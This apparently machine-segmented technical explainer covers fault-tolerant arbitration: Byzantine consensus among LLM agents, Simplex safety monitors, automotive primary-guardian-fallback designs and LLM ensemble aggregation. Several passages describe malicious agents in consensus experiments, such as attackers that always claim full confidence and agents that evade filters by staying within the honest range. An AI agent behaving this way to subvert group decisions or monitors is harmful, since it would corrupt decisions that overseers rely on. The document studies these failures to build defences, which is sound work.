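DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. Instead of running the leader-based systems, Jo and Park assumed that the leader's answer would hold a certain rank among all the answers, so the size of DecentLLMs' advantage depends on that assumption.

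Jo and Park also tested the system on one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of faulty ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system withstood six faulty evaluators but chose the bad answer when there were seven, although most evaluators were still honest. The honest evaluators' scores for one answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100, and they ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones. The bad answer was easy to recognise because it contained an advertisement and altered numbers, so a more plausible one might have won with fewer faulty evaluators.

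### Can language models reach agreement?

DecentLLMs combines the scores with a fixed formula. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can agree without such a formula. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents sent each other a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if they all settled on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number, and if all agents are honest, a rule such as "take the smallest" solves the task after one exchange.

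Without any faulty agents, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. For Qwen3-14B, mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number, which is safer for a system that can safely stop.

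Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. By the 3f + 1 rule, the group should tolerate up to seven faulty agents, but with six, the honest agents never agreed, even when they had 30 rounds instead of ten.

The researchers then added a fixed filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. When the filter removed as many proposals from each end as there were faulty agents, success rose to about 100%. It also worked when it removed six from each end and there were four or fewer faulty agents, so a designer may only need to know an upper limit on the number of faulty agents.

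These results are consistent with the classical theory, which says that a suitable procedure exists, not that every group of agents will follow one. The filter had an easy task because the faulty agents pushed towards the ends of the range, and Anand and Pappas note that they could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. Many of the results come from only ten runs per condition. Neither study let a faulty agent send different numbers to different agents, so the groups failed at an easier problem than the one that makes 3f + 1 regions necessary.

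Other models agree much more readily. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over which of them should take a goal. Agents using five of the seven models tested settled over 90% of these conflicts on the first attempt, although high agreement did not guarantee a good choice.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models on a staffing problem. Four agents each knew one private fact, and the group's decision was the middle of their estimates for each job. When the agents could explain their estimates, five of the six models decided accurately and agreed closely in at least 39 of 40 runs. No agents were malicious, and a central coordinator scheduled the rounds, so the experiment does not show that these models can manage without a coordinator.

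### When honest agents are wrong

In classical protocols, an honest computer follows the rules and calculates the right result. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that two honest AI agents may give different outputs even when they run the same model. The number of agents that are right on a given demand therefore depends partly on chance.

For example, ten agents can tolerate three faults under the 3f + 1 rule. If none is malicious but each is wrong on 10% of demands, independently of the others, more than three will be wrong on about 1.3% of demands. Correlated errors would make this more common.

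Honest agents may also change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, the wrong answer. The paper's system, Aegean, can wait until agreement has lasted for a set number of rounds, much like the persistence limit for sensors. But Aegean uses a leader, and its guarantees do not cover agents that send false messages, because it assumes that a failed agent stops responding.

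Whether agreement is good evidence of accuracy depends on what the agents exchange. In a second task, Gao gave six agents facts that included two descriptions of the same contract and another contract that had been cancelled. When the agents shared explanations, 100 of 240 runs ended in agreement, and 92 of those were accurate. When they shared only numbers, 38 runs ended in agreement, and one of those was accurate. With explanations, the group's decision was also accurate in 72 runs that did not end in agreement, so requiring agreement would have rejected those answers. If each agent sees only its neighbours' estimates, those estimates may not show whether the whole group agrees. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studies this problem in panels of 50.

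One response is to treat a wrong answer as a fault, whatever its cause. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers. The agent discards a limited number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The researchers tested the method with four strong agents, two weak ones and an attacker that always claimed full confidence. They compared it with CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' self-reported confidence.

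With all seven agents connected, the majority of the honest agents was right on 78% of 100 mathematics problems with the new method and 49% with CP-WBFT. On 30 commonsense questions, the figures were 83% and 17%. The exchange did not improve the strong agents' accuracy in mathematics, which went from 81% before it to 78% after, so the new method mainly prevented damage. Its mathematical guarantee is that an agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This does not ensure that the answers are true, and it is little help if the agent scores answers badly.

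*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts the classical bounds to agents that follow the voting rules but make mistakes. In its example, AI agents review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Enough agents approve the request for it to pass, and all of them follow the voting rules, but the request violates a security boundary. The paper proves that counting votes cannot rule out such an approval without further evidence or assumptions, such as a trusted checker or a known limit on how many honest agents will approve the same bad request.

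Their thresholds use such a limit. Suppose there are N agents, of which f may be malicious, and a request needs q approvals. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that will approve the same invalid request, and u the largest number that will fail to approve a valid one. Three conditions must hold:

- q > f + e, so that an invalid request cannot pass.
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting requests cannot both pass.
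- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a valid request can pass even if the malicious agents withhold their votes.

If honest agents never err, tolerating one malicious agent takes four agents and three approvals, which matches the 3f + 1 rule. But if two honest agents make the same mistake, they and the malicious agent can supply all three approvals. Tolerating two honest mistakes of each kind (e = u = 2) as well takes eight agents and five approvals. If all the honest agents can make the same mistake, no threshold works, however many agents there are.

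Developers have to estimate e and u by testing the agents on cases with known answers. He and Yu suggest that these estimates should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model or its tools change. An average over ordinary requests is not enough if an attacker can choose the requests, because the attacker may pick the rare cases on which many agents make the same mistake.

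## Keeping the arbiter simpler than the channels

Identical copies of an arbiter share any mistake in its design, so replication mainly protects against hardware failures. Engineers can address design mistakes by making the arbiter small enough to check thoroughly, while the channels stay as complex as the task requires.

Testing alone cannot establish that a critical arbiter is reliable enough. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) considers a computer with five processors that each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and a target failure probability of one in a billion for the whole system. To meet the target, no more than about two in a million processor failures may get past the system's defences. Confirming this by experiment would take over a million injected faults, or almost 1.9 years of non-stop testing at one fault a minute. Johnson and Butler recommend designs simple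 enough for a mathematical proof that no single failure gets through, even if this takes extra hardware. They add that a proof can still rest on wrong assumptions or incomplete requirements.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a version of the monitor described earlier, which switches to a backup when the main output looks unsafe. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

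- An **advanced controller** normally runs the system. It performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A **backup controller** performs worse but is simple enough to analyse.
- The **decision logic** chooses which of the two has control.

The decision logic only checks whether the backup could still make the system safe if the advanced controller kept control until the next check. If not, it switches to the backup immediately, while the backup can still recover. It doesn't need to determine the best action, or even whether the advanced controller is making a mistake.

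Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The decision logic runs ten times a second, and each time it assumes the worst that the advanced controller could do before the next check, which is to accelerate at 2 m/s²:

1. The vehicle would travel another 1.5 metres.
2. Its speed would rise to 15.2 m/s.
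3. The backup would then need 15.2² / (2 × 5) = 23.1 metres to stop.

The logic therefore switches to the backup if the obstacle is less than 1.5 + 23.1 = 24.6 metres away. At 26 metres, the advanced controller keeps control. If the vehicle holds its speed, the obstacle is 24.5 metres away at the next check, so the backup takes over and stops the vehicle two metres short of the obstacle.

Comparing the distance to the obstacle with the current stopping distance of 22.5 metres would be unsafe. At 23 metres, this rule would leave the advanced controller in charge for another cycle. If that controller accelerated, the vehicle would then need 23.1 metres to stop but have only 21.5 left, and would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

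The calculation uses one distance, one speed and three constants, no matter how complicated the advanced controller is. A developer can replace that controller with a much larger neural network without changing the decision logic, as long as the vehicle's acceleration and braking stay the same.

### Simplex around a neural network

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two systems with neural networks as advanced controllers. In each, a single chip runs two isolated virtual machines, one for the network and one for the backup and decision logic. This should keep the safety functions running if the network's virtual machine crashes, responds late or is attacked.

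The first system balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The backup is a standard linear controller, and the researchers estimated the range of angles and speeds from which it can recover balance. The decision logic combines two angles and two speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of this range. It switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

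In a test, a push upset the pole and the network moved it further towards instability. The backup took over and restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, while a full exchange with the network took up to 3,976 microseconds, almost the whole 4-millisecond control period.

The pendulum's logic checks only the current state, without the one-cycle prediction used in the vehicle example. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimated range was much smaller than the real one. The omission caused no failures in their experiments, but they advise designers to take it into account.

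The second system is a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through a corridor. Its network steers using a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the decision logic limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stops it until a person approves a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the logic ordered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the logic limited the speed near the walls and the rover completed the course.

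The rover also shows how hard it can be to keep the trusted part simple and independent. The researchers made the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the network, which the design is supposed to treat as untrusted, and the simulated attack removed it.

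The safety functions also needed two processor cores, Linux, and ROS 2, a large robotics software package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The network and the decision logic used the same lidar, so a lidar fault could mislead both. The study demonstrates the mechanism in individual runs and doesn't estimate a failure rate. Three of its seven authors have ties to the company that makes the isolation software.

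### Arbiters in automated driving

Self-driving cars have often used related designs because majority voting doesn't suit many driving decisions. One system may propose turning left, another turning right and a third going straight, which leaves no majority. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, uses a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary and the fallback each produce an answer, such as the position of the lane. The guardian only checks whether the primary's answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise.

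For a yes/no decision such as whether to brake, this is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of the two.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, state a theorem about the scheme. If each part fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε², as a majority vote does. To see why, let p, g and f be the failure probabilities of the primary, guardian and fallback. The combination can fail in three ways:

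- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: pg.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong: p(1 − g)f.
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong: (1 − p)gf.

The sum is pg + pf + gf − 2pgf, the same formula as for a vote among three unequal channels. If each part fails on 1% of demands, the combination fails on 0.03%.

The guardian doesn't have to be more reliable than a channel, because its mistakes matter only when the primary or the fallback is also wrong. The system still can't be more reliable than the switch that acts on the guardian's decision, but the switch's task is very simple. The theorem's weak point is the assumption of independence. If the guardian misses 10% of the primary's errors instead of 1%, perhaps because both do poorly on the same scenes, the failure probability quadruples to 0.12%.

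Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who specialises in fault-tolerant real-time systems, makes the switch a separate subsystem. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes his design, with a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system and a decision system. The underlying principle is that simple software runs on fault-tolerant hardware, while complex software exists in several different versions (abstract of the patent *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*, Helpa, Kopetz and colleagues, 2019).

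Engineers can check a simple decision program for mistakes and then run it on redundant hardware to protect it from breakdowns. They cannot check the complex driving software completely, so they rely on design diversity to protect against the mistakes they miss.

Other designs also put the strictest requirements on the smaller part. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes one in which the normal driving path, including comfort functions, needs only ordinary quality management. A reduced safety path runs alongside it and must meet ASIL D, the highest safety level for road vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a voter within an AI perception system, backed by a separate perception path that doesn't use AI.

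### What formal verification has covered

Even a small arbiter can contain a serious mistake, as the Qantas accident showed. In formal verification, engineers state the requirements mathematically and prove that the design meets them. AP, Babu and John (2025) did this for a sensor voter in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, using Rocq, software that checks every step of a proof. Rocq checked the proofs for all 16 requirements in about 23 seconds on a laptop, and the program generated from the proof has 362 lines.

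The voter follows one sensor at a time. If that sensor's reading looks faulty, the voter repeats the last good reading. After a set number of bad readings in a row, it excludes the sensor permanently and switches to a healthy one. It also reports the age and validity of its output, so the controller can detect outdated values.

One proved requirement is that the output always comes from a reading that passed the voter's checks. The A330's algorithm broke a rule of this kind when it accepted a spike without checking it at the end of the 1.2-second hold. Another requirement limits how old a repeated reading can be.

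AP and colleagues also proved limits on what any such voter can detect. Suppose healthy thermometers are accurate to within 0.5 °C, and three thermometers read 20.5, 20.5 and 21.5 °C. If the true temperature is 21.0 °C, all three are healthy. If it is 20.0 °C, the third is wrong by 1.5 °C. Comparing the readings cannot distinguish these cases. The voter therefore guarantees only that it will accept readings within 0.5 °C of the truth and reject those more than 1.5 °C away. With three sensors that report themselves healthy, this guarantee holds if at most one is wrong.

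The frozen sensors near Pamplona would have broken this condition, because two of the three were wrong at once. The proof also assumes that the sensors are synchronised, that their connections to the voter have no faults, and that no Byzantine faults occur. It would need further work to cover the unsynchronised computers on the A330 or the AFTI/F-16.

An earlier project examined the redundancy manager of the X-33, the planned prototype for a reusable NASA launch vehicle. This software kept three computers synchronised, voted on their data and excluded faulty ones. In *Verification of the Redundancy Management System for Space Launch Vehicle*, Sokolsky, Younis and colleagues translated the designers' pseudocode into a mathematical model and used a tool to search the model's possible states.

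The search found several violations of the requirements. Because of a misplaced parenthesis, a large block of code would run only once per long cycle instead of every 10 milliseconds. The pseudocode also delivered voted data one short cycle late and did not isolate faults as often as required. These last two problems arose because the designers had updated the program, but not the pseudocode, after the requirements changed.

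None of these errors was in the program the developers delivered. The analysts had themselves introduced most of the errors they found while translating the pseudocode by hand. The project showed that formal analysis can find mistakes that reviewers miss, but that its results apply only to the version analysed.

The team also analysed only 11 of 32 requirements, and most of those that involved several computers needed too much memory. In the cases it could analyse, the two healthy computers excluded the faulty one in time. The team assumed that the voting calculation itself was correct. AP and colleagues did verify the voting calculation, but only for a single voter that didn't have to exchange messages with others.

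### Writing down what counts as safe

Simplex depends on a safe condition that a simple program can check. For a car following another, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, express such a condition as a minimum distance:

Minimum distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

The rear car travels at speed *v* and may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *t*, then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car travels at speed *w* and brakes at no more than *c*. For a stationary obstacle, *w* is zero, and a response time of one 0.1-second cycle gives the 24.6 metres calculated earlier.

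The condition is reliable only if its constants are accurate. If ice reduces the braking in that example from 5 to 2 m/s², the safe distance rises from 24.6 to about 59 metres. Always assuming the worst possible ice would make the car almost unusable, so someone has to decide which risks are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that the company providing the system should be open about which risks it considers reasonable.

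The formula also needs a correct distance. A lidar can measure one directly, but finding the lane or recognising a pedestrian usually takes a neural network. The decision logic may therefore do simple arithmetic on inputs from software as complex as the channels. If that software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian will not trigger the safe condition, even if engineers have proved the arithmetic correct.

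### Finding a safe backup

The decision logic also needs something safe to switch to. TTTech Auto points out that a self-driving car has an advantage over an aircraft, since it can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane. But stopping in a busy lane or on a level crossing may be more dangerous than continuing. Whether a backup is safe depends on the situation, so the decision logic has to switch while a safe option is still available.

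Several layers of backup can help. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a planner that can continue its last manoeuvre, follow a separate fail-safe path, or make an emergency stop. A verifier checks the first two options before the car uses them, but not the emergency stop, because the car would have no other option if the stop failed the check. In simulation, the car avoided collisions even when one component proposed unsafe manoeuvres, but the designers had built the scenarios by hand.

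A backup that can only stop the car protects people but ends the journey. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulated driving tests. All the designs with a monitor detected dangerous paths from the main channel. The most basic of these then stopped the car, while others could sometimes continue, for instance when the main channel had missed an object. In the paper's own design, adding a third channel that was safer but slower did not reduce the car's speed in these tests.

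### The cost of switching needlessly

Designers often set the decision logic to switch early because they assume an unnecessary switch does no harm. This is roughly true of the pendulum, whose backup also keeps the pole upright, but a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit by the car behind.

The voting rule affects how often this happens. Suppose each of three sensors independently misses 1% of obstacles and reports an obstacle on 1% of the occasions when the road is clear.

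| The car brakes if | Needless braking on a clear road | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| At least two sensors report one | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three sensors report one | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The first rule is best if needless braking is harmless, but it causes needless braking about three times as often as a single sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats needless emergency braking as a safety problem and uses a majority vote to reduce both kinds of error. It describes a similar rule in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives the car under limited conditions. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel.

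*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the trade-off in simulation for a machine-learned driving planner. Adding a rule-based fallback layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but it made the car behave too passively 29.5% more often. The gain in safety clearly outweighs the added passivity in the simulation, though other drivers may react to a hesitant car in ways that a simulation doesn't capture.

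### From bounded actions to open-ended text

The same approach can work for AI systems outside vehicles if their actions are limited. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. A short program can allow payments only to approved suppliers, up to £500 a day, and leave all other invoices unpaid. The condition is easy to write, leaving an invoice unpaid is usually safe, and a needless delay does little harm. The program cannot check whether the company owes a payment, but it limits the damage from a mistake, much as the rover's speed limits do.

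Open-ended text is much harder to check. If a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, no short formula separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A checker would need much of the medical knowledge of the model that wrote the answer. In practice, the checker would probably be another language model, which might share the first model's errors, and the arbiter would no longer be simpler than the channels.

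The backup is also less reliable for text. The system can refuse to answer or tell the patient to ask a pharmacist, which is often sensible but may be harmful in an emergency. Needless switching is a problem here too, since a system that refuses most questions is of little use even if it gives few wrong answers.

Some text must meet a condition that a simple program can check. The hazard statement codes in the chemical-lookup study come from a fixed list, so a program could reject any code that isn't on it. This would catch invented codes, but not a real code assigned to the wrong chemical.

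Formal proofs are a much stronger example. If a language model writes a proof for Rocq, a comparatively small program can check every step, no matter how large the model is or how it found the proof. If the check fails, the system can safely discard the proof and try again. Someone still has to check that the theorem states what the user wanted to prove, because Rocq will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

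## AI systems that merge the answers of several models

A small program can check a formal proof, but most answers from language models have no such checker, so an aggregator has to compare the answers with one another or judge what they mean. The simplest aggregators only count how many models gave each answer.

### Counting short answers

When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, a program can count them as votes. The votes can all come from one model. In self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a developer asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and takes the most common answer. This corrects occasional mistakes but not those the model makes nearly every time.

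In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) tested self-consistency on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 42% with one answer to 46% with a vote among eight. It stayed at 46% with 16 answers, probably because the model kept repeating most of its remaining errors.

A vote also ignores how confident each model is. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) compared several aggregators on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Log-linear pooling was the most accurate of those that needed only one round. This method multiplies the probabilities the models give each option and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose two models give option A a probability of 60% and B 40%, while a third gives A 1% and B 99%. A majority vote picks A. Pooling gives A a score of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0036 and B a score of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.158, so it picks B. This helps if the third model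 has good reason to be confident, but otherwise one faulty model overrides two working ones, which a majority vote would have prevented.

### A vote at every step of a long task

Voting helps most when a task consists of many small steps, each with one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would typically fail within the first few thousand moves.

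The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and a program that repeated the following procedure for each move:

1. It gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again.
3. It counted identical answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.
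4. It passed the winning position on to the next step.

If the right answer has probability p on each attempt and competes with a single wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right one with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The table shows what this means for the whole puzzle, assuming that errors are independent.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no mistakes if 0.1% of answers are wrong | Chance of no mistakes if 1% are wrong |
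|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 35% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 99% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system handle a task about 1,000 times longer. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes settled nearly every step, although one step took 18 rounds.

Discarding suspicious responses helped keep errors independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When the program repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on the same step more often than chance would predict. A response's length and format, like a parity check, provide evidence about one channel without comparing it with the others.

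The method depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. If the model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time at some step, a vote that requires a lead of three will choose that move 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead raises that percentage. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether models can reliably carry out a known procedure, not whether they can find one.

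The voter was an ordinary program that compared answers exactly, and its reliability mattered because the run had a million steps. An arbiter that failed on one step in a million would have reduced the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and a judge model that failed on one step in 1,000 would almost certainly have introduced an error.

### The Six Sigma Agent's calculated error rate

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply the same idea to office work, such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and extracting clauses from contracts. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, divides a task into small actions and handles each one as follows:

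1. It collects five answers from a mix of GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.
2. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings.
3. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, that group wins. Otherwise, the system collects four more answers at a time, up to 13.
4. A language model picks the best answer from the winning group.

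The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single answer from GPT-4o mini. According to its appendix, the 3.4 figure comes from a formula for the probability that most of 13 answers are wrong, assuming each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. But that formula gives about 1.0 per million, while 3.4 is the target set by the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing. Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would have required checking almost 900,000 actions and finding no errors.

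The calculation also doesn't describe the system's procedure, which stops at five answers for most actions. By the same formula, at least four of the first five answers are wrong on about 30 actions per million. If those wrong answers agree, the system accepts them immediately, without collecting the other eight answers that could have outvoted them.

In the paper, about 11% of actions needed extra answers because the first five were too divided, which suggests that errors were not independent at the assumed rate of 5%. If they had been, two or more of the five answers would have been wrong on only 2.3% of actions. Either the models made more mistakes than the formula assumes, or they repeated each other's mistakes more often, or the software put correct answers with different wording into separate groups.

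Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors from different model families at about 0.08 and consider this harmless. Their formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of about 4,000 errors per million at that correlation. That would still be about one-twelfth of a single model's error rate, and it is a more believable estimate of what such a system might achieve.

### When two correct answers share no words

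To vote on free-text answers, an aggregator needs some way to compare their meaning. "Take the tablet with food" and "Swallow one pill during meals" give the same advice but share no words, so exact-match voting would count them as a disagreement. "Never take the tablet with food" adds only one word to the first instruction but means the opposite.

The problem also affects camera-based object detectors, since two runs can differ slightly and both be right. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes comparing the meaning of the outputs and making the channels more diverse, for example by adding a little random noise to each one's input.

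Kankariya and Arık also tried self-consistency on 300 hard finance questions that require long answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.271 with a single answer, 0.240 with eight and 0.242 with 16. Voting slightly lowered the model's score here, although it had improved the score on short answers.

Instead of counting matching answers, a system can pick the one nearest the middle. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) builds on a method that averages the embeddings of all the answers and returns the answer closest to that average. Like taking the middle of three thermometer readings, this can fail when most of the answers are wrong in the same direction. Embeddings may also miss small differences that matter. A similarity threshold loose enough to group "$5M" with "$5,000,000" might also group it with "$6 million".

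### Three conflicting answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how many people lived in a town in 2021 and how much the population had grown since 2011. The town grew from 50,000 to 52,000 people, while the surrounding district grew from 65,000 to 78,000. Three models answer:

- **Model A:** 52,000 people, up from 50,000 in 2011.
- **Model B:** 78,000 people, up 20% since 2011.
- **Model C:** About 78,000 residents, which is 13,000 more than ten years earlier.

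Model A is right. Models B and C have both used the figures for the district.

| Aggregator | Possible output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact vote on the full text | No answer | All three texts differ, so there is no majority |
| Vote on the 2021 population | 78,000 | Drops the correct minority answer |
| Judge | Any of the three answers | Right if the judge recognises that B and C describe the district, wrong if it follows the majority |
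| Synthesiser | 78,000 people, up 56% from 50,000 in 2011 | Blends figures for two different areas and adds a growth rate that no model gave |
| Synthesiser | 52,000 people, up from 50,000 in 2011 | Right, but hides the fact that two of the three models disagreed |

The mistake in the blended answer is the hardest to detect. Each population figure comes from a candidate answer, and 78,000 is 56% more than 50,000, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

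### Judges that follow the majority

A judge is more accurate than a majority vote only if it picks correct minority answers more often than it rejects correct majority answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these two cases separately, using small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

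| Aggregator | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads the answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor, the paper's own method | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The ordinary judge rejected 10.4% of correct majority answers and chose only 6.7% of correct minority answers. It would be as accurate as a majority vote only if correct minority answers were about one and a half times as common as correct majority answers, which is unlikely with reasonably good models. AgentAuditor would match the vote even if correct minority answers were only 4% as common.

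Judges did better on AMC, a set of harder competition problems, where the ordinary judge was right in 83% of the majority cases and 73% of the minority cases. Across four mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the ordinary judge's average accuracy was within about one point of the vote's, while AgentAuditor's was about three points higher.

AgentAuditor divides each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. Where the tree branches, a judge reads the shared reasoning and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch. This takes 45% fewer tokens than having a judge read every answer in full. The researchers had noticed that judges tend to favour the branch that more models support, so they trained theirs on examples in which support was a poor guide to the right answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) also uses training to address this problem,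 but its aggregator writes a new solution instead of picking a branch.

An aggregator can treat an answer as stronger evidence just because it is repeated. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna as an aggregator on 200 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining several facts. Luna had no documents to consult. It received no candidate answers, one answer, three copies of one answer, or answers from three different models.

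| What the aggregator received | Accuracy with weaker candidate models | Accuracy with stronger candidate models |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Answers from three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Three copies of an answer contain no more information than one, yet repetition lowered accuracy by about six points when the candidates were weak and raised it by about three when they were strong. This is worrying for systems that combine similar models, because mistakes the models share will look like confirmation.

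The order of the candidates may matter too. A study by Atharv Naphade, cited by Kim, found that the order in which models read several documents can affect how they merge them. In Kim's check on 60 questions, moving the only candidate from the first position to the last changed the results by an amount that could easily be due to chance. A developer can test a judge by shuffling the candidates and counting how often its choice changes.

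Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. A judge from the same family as one of the channels may therefore give that channel's answers extra weight. The text a judge reads can also mislead it.

### Synthesisers

Many systems that combine several candidate answers into a new one follow Mixture-of-Agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Models in the first layer answer the question, models in each later layer read the previous layer's answers and write improved ones, and a final model writes the output.

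Researchers soon questioned whether the models had to be different. Chen cites a 2025 study by Wenzhe Li and colleagues, who found that combining several answers from the single best model often worked better than mixing models, because weaker models lowered the quality of the answers being combined. In Chen's own test with models of similar quality, the more varied group did better. Both results make sense if diversity helps only when it doesn't require adding much weaker models.

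Kim's FRAMES results also show how much the quality of the candidates matters. The aggregator was five points less accurate with weak candidates than when it answered alone, and 15.5 points more accurate with strong ones. The gain may not have come from merging, though. In an earlier test with a slightly different setup, the best of the strong candidates, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 61.5% alone, compared with 62.0% for all three merged, so the other two added little.

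Information can also get lost between the candidates and the synthesiser. In another of Kim's experiments, the candidates read documents and the aggregator saw only their answers:

| What the aggregator read | Accuracy on FRAMES | Accuracy on MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | 65.6% | 91.0% |
| Only the candidates' answers | 47.2% | 74.7% |
| Both | 65.7% | 80.7% |

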